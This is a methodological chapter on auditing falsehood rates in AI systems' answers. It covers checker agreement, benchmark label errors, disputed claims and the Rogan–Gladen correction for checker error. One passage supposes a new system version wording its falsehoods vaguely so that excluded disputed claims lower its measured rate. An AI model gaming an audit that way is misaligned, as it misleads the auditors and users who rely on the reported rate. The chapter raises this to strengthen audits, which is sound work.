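Even the one contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone". Carson had written that anyone caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took the word to mean illegal immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to include any American.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as disagreement. Lim's kappa counts differences in rating, whereas Lee and colleagues counted only opposite verdicts on what they judged to be the same claim. Before they narrowed the count, the outlets they compared disagreed on three claims in ten, which seems much closer to Lim's result. Neither figure quite suits an auditor. The 57 pairs about different claims should be excluded, which leaves 692. If the 98 differences caused by Snopes's extra labels are also set aside, the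 outlets rated 73 claims differently because of focus, timing or interpretation, or about one in ten of the 692. Many of those differences would disappear if the outlets could only answer true or false, since "False" and "Mostly False" would both count as false.

The samples also differ, because candidates' campaign statements are often deliberately vague, while a rumour usually makes a definite claim. Only 29% of Snopes's articles and 11% of PolitiFact's ended in a rating of true or mostly true, so two outlets would often agree on "false" by chance. This is the prevalence effect in reverse, with falsehoods as the common case, and raw percentage agreement does not correct for it. The outlets also read each other's work. PolitiFact's article on the DMX rumour cited the one from Snopes, so the two verdicts were not independent.

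Older studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Michelle Amazeen found that fact-checkers gave consistent verdicts on political advertisements from 2008 and 2012. Morgan Marietta and colleagues (2015) found that outlets agreed that the climate was changing but disagreed about the national debt.

Annotators who follow shared rules don't necessarily agree more. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real-world claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its annotators searched the web for evidence and chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Several rounds of annotation were meant to catch missing context and thin evidence, but the kappa for agreement on verdicts was still only 0.619.

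All these claims had attracted a fact-checker's attention, generally because somebody doubted them. Most statements in an AI system's answers are ones nobody would dispute, such as the name of a capital city or a boiling point. The disagreement rates above are therefore a poor guide to the average claim in an audit, though they are probably a fair guide to the political and contentious claims.

### Checkers of model output

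Studies of AI-generated answers report higher agreement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled 900 answers that three small open models gave to questions from public collections, and a second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific detail, such as a name or date. The annotators could search the web when the reference did not settle a detail. They agreed on 271 of the 300 answers, giving a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879).

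Landis and Koch would call this "almost perfect", but about 45% of the answers in the full set were hallucinated, and kappa is near its highest for a given error rate when true and false answers are almost evenly split. The observed disagreement of 9.7% is what would result if each annotator independently mislabeled about 5% of true answers and 5% of false ones. With the same error rates on claims of which 0.6% were false, they would still disagree on 9.7%, but their kappa would be 0.09. This is only an illustration, since real annotators would presumably make fewer mistakes on the easy claims that fill an ordinary audit. Still, the 29 disagreements mean that at least 4.8% of the two annotators' labels were wrong, which is several times the falsehood rates that developers now report.

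Agreement also varied with the kind of question. The annotators differed on 6 of 102 answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on 9 of 99 on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions. They differed on 14 of 99 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and kappa there was 0.690. About 30% of answers were hallucinated on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, so prevalence does not explain the lower agreement on TruthfulQA. Questions about misconceptions may be harder to label, but the samples are small, and Valjakka and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the differences.

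Checkers sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Valjakka and colleagues first told seven automated judges to count as an error any claim that the reference answer did not support. Under this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had kappas between 0.02 and 0.31 with the human labels, depending on which model had written the answers. In 381 of its 385 disagreements with the annotator, GPT-5.4 flagged an answer that the annotator had passed. Many answers added a true detail that the short reference lacked, and the judge had been told to count such details as errors. When the researchers instead told it that absence from the reference was not an error, its kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.78, with disagreements in both directions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 started at about 0.7 and gained little, apparently because it had interpreted the first instruction more leniently.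 A low kappa between a judge and a human can therefore mean that they are using different definitions, even if each applies its own correctly.

With the better instruction, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotator on 11% of the answers from two of the three models and on 19% of those from the third. The second human disagreed with the annotator on 9.7%. So for two of the models, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotator about as often as another person did, and some of its apparent errors may well have been the annotator's.

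Two other studies report kappas above 0.9. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German, each answerable from a single Wikipedia page. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, labelled the claims in the answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.797 on a random sample from before this filtering, with 511 claims, and 0.922 on a different sample from the filtered set, with 865 claims.

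*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic. One of its two collections contains 14,059 answers from 17 AI models to 827 questions. Two annotators labelled the answers against verified answers and supporting evidence, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.940 and 0.977 for every model. On the second collection, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

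### How short answers, answer keys and filtering raise agreement

The answers in these studies are short, so they contain few details that one checker might notice and another overlook. Those in MUCH averaged 97 characters, about one sentence, and the annotators checked about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. Longer answers do seem to produce more disagreement. The answers that Dentan and colleagues removed because the two OpenAI models disagreed contained 8.5 claims on average, compared with 4.3 in those they kept. (They give 5.3 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering.) Part of the difference between the removed and kept answers arises because an answer with more claims has more chances of at least one disagreement.

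Checkers who have an answer key can skip most of the work on which they could differ. One question in the Arabic competition was what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered 1945. According to the key, he graduated that year from the University of Damascus. The model got the year right but accepted a false premise, and the answer is labelled "hallucinated". Without a key, one checker might look up the year and pass the answer while another looked up the university and flagged it. With the key, both would probably notice the mismatch. But a mistake in the key would mislead both equally, so the kappa mainly measures how consistently two people compare an answer with a text. When an auditor samples ordinary conversations, the checkers have no key and must find the evidence themselves.

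Filtering removes the claims that cause disagreement. Alansari and colleagues report that unclear questions were discarded from the first collection before anyone labelled an answer, and that questions were selected because they consistently led models to hallucinate. Discarding unclear questions makes labelling easier, and the selection keeps hallucinations common, which prevents the prevalence effect from lowering kappa. In MUCH, the filter discarded 39% of the claims. Dentan and colleagues also dropped a "neutral" label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

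These choices make sense for a benchmark, which needs clean labels more than representative claims. An auditor who filtered claims the same way would change the rate being measured. If the auditor in the example audit discarded the 106 claims on which the two checkers disagreed, that would remove only 2% of all claims but about 8 of the 30 false ones, because the checkers miss some falsehoods and seldom miss the same ones. The checkers would agree on every remaining claim, but the true falsehood rate among those claims would be 0.46% instead of 0.6%.

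### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

Checking longer answers without an answer key is much slower and harder. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest studies of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in almost half of the answers, and major problems with accuracy in a fifth.

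Each broadcaster asked the four assistants 30 shared questions in its own language, and its journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The 271 journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion, and the separation of opinion from fact. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The EBU does not describe a second, independent rating of any answer, and it mentions going back to "the original evaluator" during its checks, which suggests that one journalist rated each answer.

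To keep the ratings consistent, the organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. A team at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue and whether the journalist had classified it correctly, and resolved inconsistencies by comparing similar cases. The central team then reviewed the data again. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but the EBU describes no similar search for significant errors in answers that a journalist had passed, so the procedure was more likely to lower the count of significant issues than to raise it. It also would not catch a standard that was too strict or too lenient if a whole newsroom shared it.

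The account of the methods gives no kappa, alpha or raw agreement, so readers cannot tell how often two journalists would have rated the same answer differently. The spread in results suggests that this might have been common. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the shared questions. With samples of that size, chance alone would put nearly all broadcasters between about 36% and 54% on the first measure and between about 13% and 27% on the second. The rest of the spread must come from real differences between the answers, which varied with language and available sources, or from some raters being stricter than others. The EBU names both as likely contributors.

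The published data cannot separate the two because no two broadcasters rated the same answers. Four of them (the BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR) worked in English and could have rated a few dozen of each other's answers, but even that would have taken a lot of time. Journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, compared with ten seconds for a claim in MUCH.

### The human check of OpenAI's GPT-5 grader

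The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that human reviewers agreed with one of OpenAI's graders on 75% of claims. The grader, a language model with web access, extracted the claims from responses to typical ChatGPT prompts and looked for errors. The reviewers independently judged whether the same claims were correct. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

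The 75% agreement rate is hard to reconcile with the error rates in the same document. On those prompts, the grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as incorrect. Two checkers disagree about a claim only when exactly one of them flags it, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their flag rates. If the humans flagged no more claims than the grader did, the two disagreed on at most 9% of claims and agreed on at least 91%. For them to disagree on 25%, the humans would have had to flag at least 20.5%, more than four times the grader's rate. But OpenAI found that the grader caught more errors than the humans did.

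Under that assumption about the humans, we calculate that the 75% agreement cannot describe a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. The card does not give the number of claims the humans checked, the models that made them, or how OpenAI selected them. Including claims from the older o3 would hardly explain the figure. The grader flagged 12.7% of o3's claims, so disagreement could be at most 25.4%, and a disagreement of 25% would require the humans and the grader to have flagged almost entirely different claims.

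The figure is even less useful for judging the rates of about 1% or less on the public LongFact and FActScore prompts, because OpenAI reports the human check only for the grader it used on ChatGPT prompts, not for o3. At a flag rate of 1%, the same reasoning would limit disagreement to 2%.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI deliberately included many flagged claims in the sample, which would be sensible because a random 200 claims from gpt-5-thinking would contain only about nine. But the agreement rate then depends on the share of flagged claims. Suppose that half the sample was flagged, and that the humans rejected half of the flags and found no errors in the claims that the grader had passed. Agreement would be 75%. On a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims, the same humans and grader would agree 98% of the time, and the humans would put the model's error rate at about 2%.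 Suppose instead that the humans rejected 40% of the flags and found errors in 10% of the claims that the grader had passed. Agreement in the half-flagged sample would again be 75%, and the grader would still have found more errors in that sample than the humans had. But on a random sample, the humans would put the error rate at about 12%.

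## Claims whose truth is contested and reference answers that are wrong

Some claims, such as "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain", have no single right verdict. A claim is disputed if careful fact-checkers still disagree about it because its meaning or the evidence is unsettled. When falsehoods are rare, an audit can easily contain more disputed claims than clear falsehoods, and the measured rate of falsehoods then depends mostly on how the auditor counts the disputed claims.

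### Kinds of disputed claim

The table below gives one example of each main kind. The examples about skunks and coins come from *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024), and the one about overpopulation comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025).

| What is unsettled | Example | Why careful checkers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified wording | "You cannot have a skunk as a pet." | The law varies by country, and the claim names none. |
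| Vague term | "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK." | "Can" may mean "it is possible to" or "the law allows it". |
| Conflicting good sources | "Chopin was born on 1 March 1810." | The family gave this date, but the baptismal record gives 22 February. |
| Literally true but misleading | "Burglaries in the city fell by 10% last year." | They had doubled the year before. |
| Unverifiable | "This is not considered overpopulation." | Nothing shows what "this" refers to. |

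Checkers will agree more often if the auditor sets a rule in advance, such as judging only the literal meaning of a claim, but a different rule would have produced a different falsehood rate.

People use the word "unverifiable" to mean several things. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a dataset of about 1,900 claims from AI answers, with one label for statements that can't be true or false, such as opinions, and another for claims too garbled to interpret. Only the 20 garbled claims were left out. The annotators of *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations with chatbots, used the term more broadly. Of 52 chatbot turns they newly classed as unverifiable, 18 consisted mainly of opinions or expressions of uncertainty, but 34 contained factual claims that were unsupported or contradicted. An auditor who discarded everything labeled unverifiable could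 therefore miss real falsehoods.

Plain labelling mistakes are different because nobody defends them on a second reading. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found one in a dataset of chatbot replies. According to the source text, Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent with it. More care would have prevented this mistake, but even a careful checker can't tell which country the skunk claim is about.

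### Several readings of one claim

The claims in AMBIFC began as yes/no questions from real users. Crowdworkers rewrote the questions as statements and compared each statement with passages of up to 20 sentences from a Wikipedia page. They marked each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral, and could say they were unsure. Two annotators read each passage, and three more read it if it contained evidence, so every passage with evidence has at least five verdicts.

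One of the claims is that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. According to the evidence, the answer depends on whether all parties consent, so annotators who understand the passage can still disagree about the label. An annotator who imagines a secret recording will call the claim true, one who imagines a recording that everybody has agreed to will call it false, and a third may choose "neutral" because the claim doesn't mention consent.

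Glockner and colleagues separated out the passages on which at least one annotator had expressed doubt, either by marking a verdict as uncertain or by calling a neutral passage relevant. Among passages with five or more verdicts, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.206 for the doubtful ones and 0.553 for the rest. They infer that the disagreement comes from ambiguity rather than carelessness, since annotators knew which passages were difficult. Doubt alone doesn't prove that a passage is ambiguous, because people are also unsure about hard questions that have one right answer.

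A linguist on the team classified 364 items by the kind of inference they required. Agreement fell most when a claim contained a vague term, when it was broader than the evidence, or when the verdict rested on what was only likely. These and other features, such as negation and length, explained 37% of the variation in agreement. The team also reviewed about 12,500 pieces of annotators' work and found that 3.2% broke the guidelines. The share of plain mistakes in the whole dataset may be lower, because the team had checked error-prone annotators more often.

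In a third result, from 15,814 especially contested passages, annotators who gave the same verdict agreed more on which sentences were evidence (alpha 0.565) than annotators as a whole did (0.264). Different readings would produce such a gap, but part of it comes from the instructions, which required annotators who found no evidence to choose "neutral".

Much of this disagreement would not affect a falsehood rate. Only 42% of the doubtful passages had at least one "refuting" verdict. On the other 58%, annotators differed at most over whether the passage supported the claim or was neutral, and neither verdict marks the claim as false. The annotators also judged one passage at a time, and a fact-checker who could search further would settle some of the cases.

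### Using model verdicts to find bad labels

Seo and colleagues wanted to find out how many labels in existing fact-checking benchmarks were wrong or debatable without reading every example. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each consisted of a statement, a document and a human label for whether the document supported the statement. The search had three steps:

1. Four language models gave their own verdicts, with reasons. On about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
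2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assessed whether the reasoning behind each dissenting verdict was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything about the example was debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

The researchers concluded that the original label was wrong when both reviewers accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable. This happened for 117 of the 1,749 examples, or 6.7% (the paper's introduction gives 6.6%). Another 159 examples, or 9.1%, were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in the other 68, about one in five of the disagreements that reached a human reviewer.

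One ambiguous statement was that the bookmaker Paddy Power had apologised for an offensive tweet. According to the document, the company deleted the tweet, and a spokesperson said it was a joke and no offence was meant. Readers would disagree about whether that was an apology.

These percentages are minimums for the 1,749 examples, since nobody reviewed the 1,405 that the models had not flagged. They are a poor guide to the original benchmarks, as Seo and colleagues warn. Before the search began, a language model had discarded about 42% of the statements as ambiguous or unverifiable, and the researchers had balanced the two labels.

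Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The method probably caused some of this shift, because people reviewed an example only if at least one of four general-purpose language models had disagreed with its label. The corrections therefore tend to favour models that judge as those four do. The researchers left the four out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini.

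The same selection helps to explain why o1 scored lower on the ambiguous examples than Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Those examples were in the set because strong models had rejected their labels. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases inconsistently, which may also be true.

The changes mostly affected the "unsupported" label. The collection started with about 870 examples of each kind and ended with about 900 labelled supported and 693 unsupported. If human fact-checkers make the same kind of error in an audit, it will tend to raise the measured falsehood rate.

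### Errors in an answer key

Every system that takes a test is graded against the same reference answers, so a wrong one penalises every system that answers correctly. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions with one reference answer each. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reduced it to 1,000 questions and corrected errors.

The researchers removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions, and then compared the reference answers with other sources. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one distinct answer according to the sources. They dropped another 44 because the sources did not support the reference number to within 5%. They also corrected dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question.

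The 145 discarded questions are 12% of the 1,218, but the share of such questions in the original set is probably lower. Haas and colleagues had preferentially kept questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are more likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is bad.

The original grading instructions also required too much precision. One question asks for the length of the Cape Town Cycle Tour in 1989. The reference answer was 105 km, so the grader marked an answer of 103 km as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 103 to 107 km. Rewriting numerical answers as ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. Removing the 101 ambiguous questions had raised it by about as much, from 54.0 to 56.1.

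Accepting a range of answers is also a choice about how accurate an answer must be. Another question asks for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which the key gives as 2,111,578. The new key accepts any answer within about 5% of that, so a model could be wrong by 100,000 visitors and still be marked correct.

More carefully built answer keys still contain some errors. For *ListQA* (2026), a set of questions whose answers are lists, a second annotator checked every question. A later audit of 481 questions still found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) re-examined 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43, just under 2% of the collection. An error rate near 2% is good for a benchmark, but it is about three times the true falsehood rate in the example audit.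 If each of the eight errors in *ListQA* caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a system that answered all 481 questions correctly would still have a measured error rate of 1.7%.

### How the verdict scale creates disagreement

Checkers can agree about the facts and still choose different labels, as the comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact showed. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) asked five language-model systems to judge 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company whose chief executive is Jordanov. The systems had to label each claim "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false", and the prompt did not define these terms. All five chose the same label for 328 claims: 204 true, 120 false, 4 misleading and none mostly true.

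A commenter in a Hacker News thread about the study's results, *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, pointed to the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Claude Opus 4.7 rated it misleading, and every other system rated it false. The study counts that as a disagreement, though presumably none of the systems treated the claim as true.

Unanimity is harder to reach in the middle of a rating scale because a checker who is slightly stricter or more lenient than the others can move a "mostly true" rating in either direction, but a "true" rating only down. This would happen even if the claims in the middle were no harder to judge than those at the ends.

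In August, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) presented a second version with five verdicts, each with a short definition. All five systems agreed on 365 of 997 claims. They were unanimous about half the time when most of them chose "true" or "false", but only 5% to 11% of the time when most chose the same one of the three verdicts in between. The share of claims that one system called true and another called false fell from 21% to 3%. The definitions may have helped, but the claims and the models were also new, and all five systems could now search the web.

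The August figures also show how strongly a falsehood rate depends on which ratings the auditor counts as false. If only "false" counts, the five systems' rates on the same claims range from 11% to 23%, so one system finds about twice as many falsehoods as another. If "mostly false" counts as well, the rates range from 23% to 28%, so the systems nearly agree on the total, though they may have flagged different claims. The May figures show the same pattern, with rates of 17% to 40% for "false" alone and 36% to 44% when "misleading" is included.

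Extra labels also make it harder to resolve a disagreement by choosing one side. In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and Claude often chose "partially supported" or "not supported" where GPT-5-mini had chosen "supported". A human then settled each disagreement, and in about one in ten chose a label that neither model had given.

Judges may split because a claim is ambiguous or because they are unreliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell what an automated verifier is able to check, found that the same model reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not, which is evidence of unreliability. The study also found that models confidently contradicted each other, and it reasons that they should all be unsure if a question is ambiguous. This second finding is weaker evidence, because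 models that are nearly always confident will contradict each other confidently about ambiguous claims too. In the August study, models rated their certainty at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, even though they failed to agree on 63% of the claims.

### Ways to count disputed claims

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 claims, of which 12 are clearly false, 60 are disputed and the rest are clearly true. To set aside ordinary errors, suppose the checkers judge every clear claim correctly. The measured falsehood rate then depends on how the auditor treats the 60 disputed claims.

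| Treatment of the 60 disputed claims | Calculation | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as false | 12 / 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Exclude them | 12 / 1,940 | 0.62% |
| Majority vote, which finds 20 false | 32 / 2,000 | 1.6% |
| Soft labels | 40 / 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Count all as false | 72 / 2,000 | 3.6% |

The estimated falsehood rate is six times as high if all the disputed claims count as false as it is if none do. A larger sample would not narrow this gap if the share of disputed claims stayed the same. By comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the rate based on the 12 clear falsehoods alone runs from about 0.3% to 1%. Uncertainty about the checkers' own error rates would widen the range further. An auditor can also arrive at the higher estimate unintentionally by using the "strict" rule that Nahum and colleagues describe, which counts a claim as false if even one annotator flags it.

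Excluding disputed claims gives almost the same rate as treating them all as true. It can also reward evasive wording. Suppose a new version of the system words half of its clear falsehoods so vaguely that checkers disagree about them. This leaves 6 clear falsehoods and 66 disputed claims, and the rate falls from 0.62% to 0.31% even though only the wording has changed. The auditor would notice only if the report also gave the number of excluded claims.

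A majority vote gives every claim a definite verdict, but it treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote. Glockner and colleagues calculated that a single combined label would match 93% of their annotators' verdicts on passages without doubt, but only 67% on doubtful ones. The combined label would therefore ignore a third of the verdicts on the claims where opinions differed.

Soft labels record the share of checkers who flagged a claim, so a claim flagged by two of five counts as 0.4 of a falsehood. In the example, if three of five checkers flagged each of the 20 claims that the majority found false, and two of five flagged each of the other 40 disputed claims, the disputed claims add 20 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 28 to the 12 clear falsehoods, which gives 2.0%. This is also the average of the rates the five checkers would have reported separately.

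Soft labels depend less than majority labels on who is on the panel. Suppose one of the five checkers passed all 40 claims that received two flags, and the auditor replaces this checker with a stricter one who flags them all. Each of those claims now has three flags, so the majority rate rises from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the soft rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

The weakness of soft labels is that they also preserve checkers' mistakes. Suppose each of the five checkers wrongly flags 1% of the 1,928 clearly true claims, independently of the others. Soft labels would include all those false alarms in the rate, raising it by almost one percentage point. A majority vote would remove nearly all of them, because three checkers would very rarely make the same mistake on the same claim. A majority vote is therefore better for claims that have a right answer, and soft labels for those that don't,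 but when only one checker flags a claim, an auditor can't always tell which kind of claim it is.

### Noise or information

Many researchers regard disagreement as noise to be removed before computing a score. Nahum and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source, and had a group of language models relabel them. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either verdict. The original labels were wrong in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. On 222 doubtful examples, the experts agreed with each other 75.7% of the time at first and 93.2% of the time after discussing their differences. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, and a small trained model fell from second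 to eighth.

On this view, most apparent disputes are mistakes that nobody has yet discussed, and a soft label would record those mistakes as opinions. *DeepFact* (2026) found something similar when it inspected 36 cases in which an automated checker contradicted a benchmark's label, and it attributed 32 of them to label noise. But that category includes subjective and ambiguous claims, which better labelling would not settle. *AutoVerifier* (2026) separates such causes, sorting 80 disagreements into real errors by the checker, underspecified reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and reference answers that are probably wrong.

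Others hold that disagreement is informative. An auditor who gives one label to a claim with several reasonable readings has chosen one of them, and readers can't tell which from the published rate. In the example above, both rates could be correct, with 0.6% being the share of claims that are false on every reasonable reading and 3.6% the share that are false on at least one. A developer comparing two models may want the first, while someone who relies on an AI system for tax advice might care more about the second. The AMBIFC results support this view, because disagreement there was linked to vagueness and missing detail in the claims much more strongly than annotator carelessness alone would explain.

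The two sides have partly studied different material. Nahum and colleagues asked whether a text matched a source, which can usually be settled by checking the source. The claims in AMBIFC came from people who had not seen the evidence, so the wording often did not fit the evidence. Answers from AI systems contain both kinds of claims.

Discussion between checkers is a reasonable way to separate them, although an expert who gives way to a colleague was not necessarily wrong. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, discussion reduced the number of disagreements from about 54 to 15. If the 60 disputed claims in the example were only first-round disagreements, and discussion settled the same proportion of them, about 17 would remain. The gap between the best and worst cases would then shrink from 3 percentage points to just over 0.8, which is still larger than the 0.6% of claims that were clearly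 false from the start.

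## Correcting the rate with known sensitivity and specificity

An auditor who knows a checker's error rates can allow for its errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Solving the measured-rate equation, p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1), for π gives

π̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The hat on π̂ marks an estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

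In the example audit, 75 flags among 5,000 claims give a measured rate of 1.5%, so the corrected rate is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.84, or 0.60%. The same calculation can be done in counts. If all 5,000 claims were true, the checker would raise about 50 false alarms, 25 fewer than the 75 flags observed. The checker flags a false claim with probability 0.85 and a true one with probability 0.01, so each claim that is false rather than true adds 0.84 flags on average. The 25 extra flags therefore imply about 30 false claims. The auditor still can't tell from the correction which of the 75 flags are right.

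The formula needs a checker that flags false claims more often than true ones. If the checker flags both equally often, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is zero and the formula is undefined. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the measured rate is then the same whatever the true rate is.

When a checker has the same error rates on two systems, its false alarms cancel out, and the corrected difference is (p₁ − p₂) / (Se + Sp − 1). An auditor who knows the specificity only roughly can therefore still estimate an improvement fairly well.

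### Negative estimates

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the checker's error rates from a calibration set, which consists of claims with trusted labels that the checker also judges. Suppose the auditor tries the example checker on 400 true claims and 100 false ones. It flags 4 of the true claims and 85 of the false ones, so the estimated error rates happen to be exactly right. But chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer false alarms. The table shows how this would change the corrected rate if the number of flags in the audit stayed at 75.

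| False alarms among 400 known-true claims | Probability | Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 0.50% | 1.18% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.89% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.00% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 16% | 1.25% | 0.30% |
| 6 | 10% | 1.50% | 0.00% |
| 7 | 6% | 1.75% | −0.30% |

One extra false alarm moves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points, half the true falsehood rate. With seven or more, the estimated false-alarm rate is higher than the measured rate, so the corrected rate is negative. The number of flags in the audit also varies by chance. With both sources of variation, about one audit in six would produce a negative estimate.

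For a single audit, replacing a negative estimate with zero brings it closer to the truth, because no system has a negative falsehood rate. But a reader may take the zero as evidence that the system never states falsehoods, when it only means that the audit could not separate the system's falsehoods from the checker's false alarms.

Truncating at zero also biases any average over several audits, because it removes errors on only one side. If many auditors each tested a flawless system with their own calibration set of this size, their untruncated estimates would average about zero, while their truncated estimates would average about a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who plans to combine audits should therefore keep the negative estimates, and a single audit should come with an interval.

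### How precise the corrected rate is

Three quantities in the formula come from samples: the measured rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. If their errors are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of audited claims, m₀ the number of known-true claims in the calibration set and m₁ the number of known-false ones. The square root is the standard error. This is an application of the delta method, which replaces a curved formula with a straight line close to the estimate and adds up the resulting errors. The multipliers show why specificity matters so much here: (1 − π)² is almost 1, while π² is 0.000036. The table gives the contribution of each term in the example audit.

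| Source of uncertainty | Sample size | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims were sampled | 5,000 | 0.20 points | 10.8% |
| Specificity | 400 | 0.59 points | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 100 | 0.03 points | 0.2% |
| All three | | 0.62 points | 100% |

The corrected rate is 0.60% with a standard error of 0.62 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from −0.6% to 1.8%. Checking ten times as many claims would lower the standard error only to 0.59 points, because most of the error comes from estimating specificity. The auditor would need about 14,000 known-true claims to reduce that part to 0.1 points, which would bring the total standard error down to 0.23 points with the original number of checked claims.

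A better checker also helps, because the specificity term is roughly proportional to the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same 400 known-true claims would give a specificity part of about 0.19 points. But two times in three, this checker would raise no false alarms on the 400 claims. The formula would then give a specificity of 100% with zero uncertainty, even though zero false alarms in 400 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%, which is more than the true falsehood rate. The approximate variance is least reliable for very good checkers with small calibration sets.

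### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-studied case of this problem is a COVID-19 antibody survey from early April 2020. Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. One version of the analysis took the test's error rates from earlier trials, in which 2 of 401 known negative samples (0.5%) and 103 of 122 known positive samples (84%) had tested positive. These numbers are very close to those in the example audit, with infected people in place of false claims.

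After weighting the sample to match the county's population, the first preprint estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of people had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count and a death rate among the infected of 0.12% to 0.2%. Studies of areas with outbreaks had suggested a rate of 0.5% to 1%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, concluded that the preprint had not properly accounted for uncertainty about specificity.

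Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the unweighted numbers gives a prevalence (the share of people with antibodies) of 1.2%. The delta method gives a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. The 95% interval, 0.2% to 2.1%, just excludes zero.

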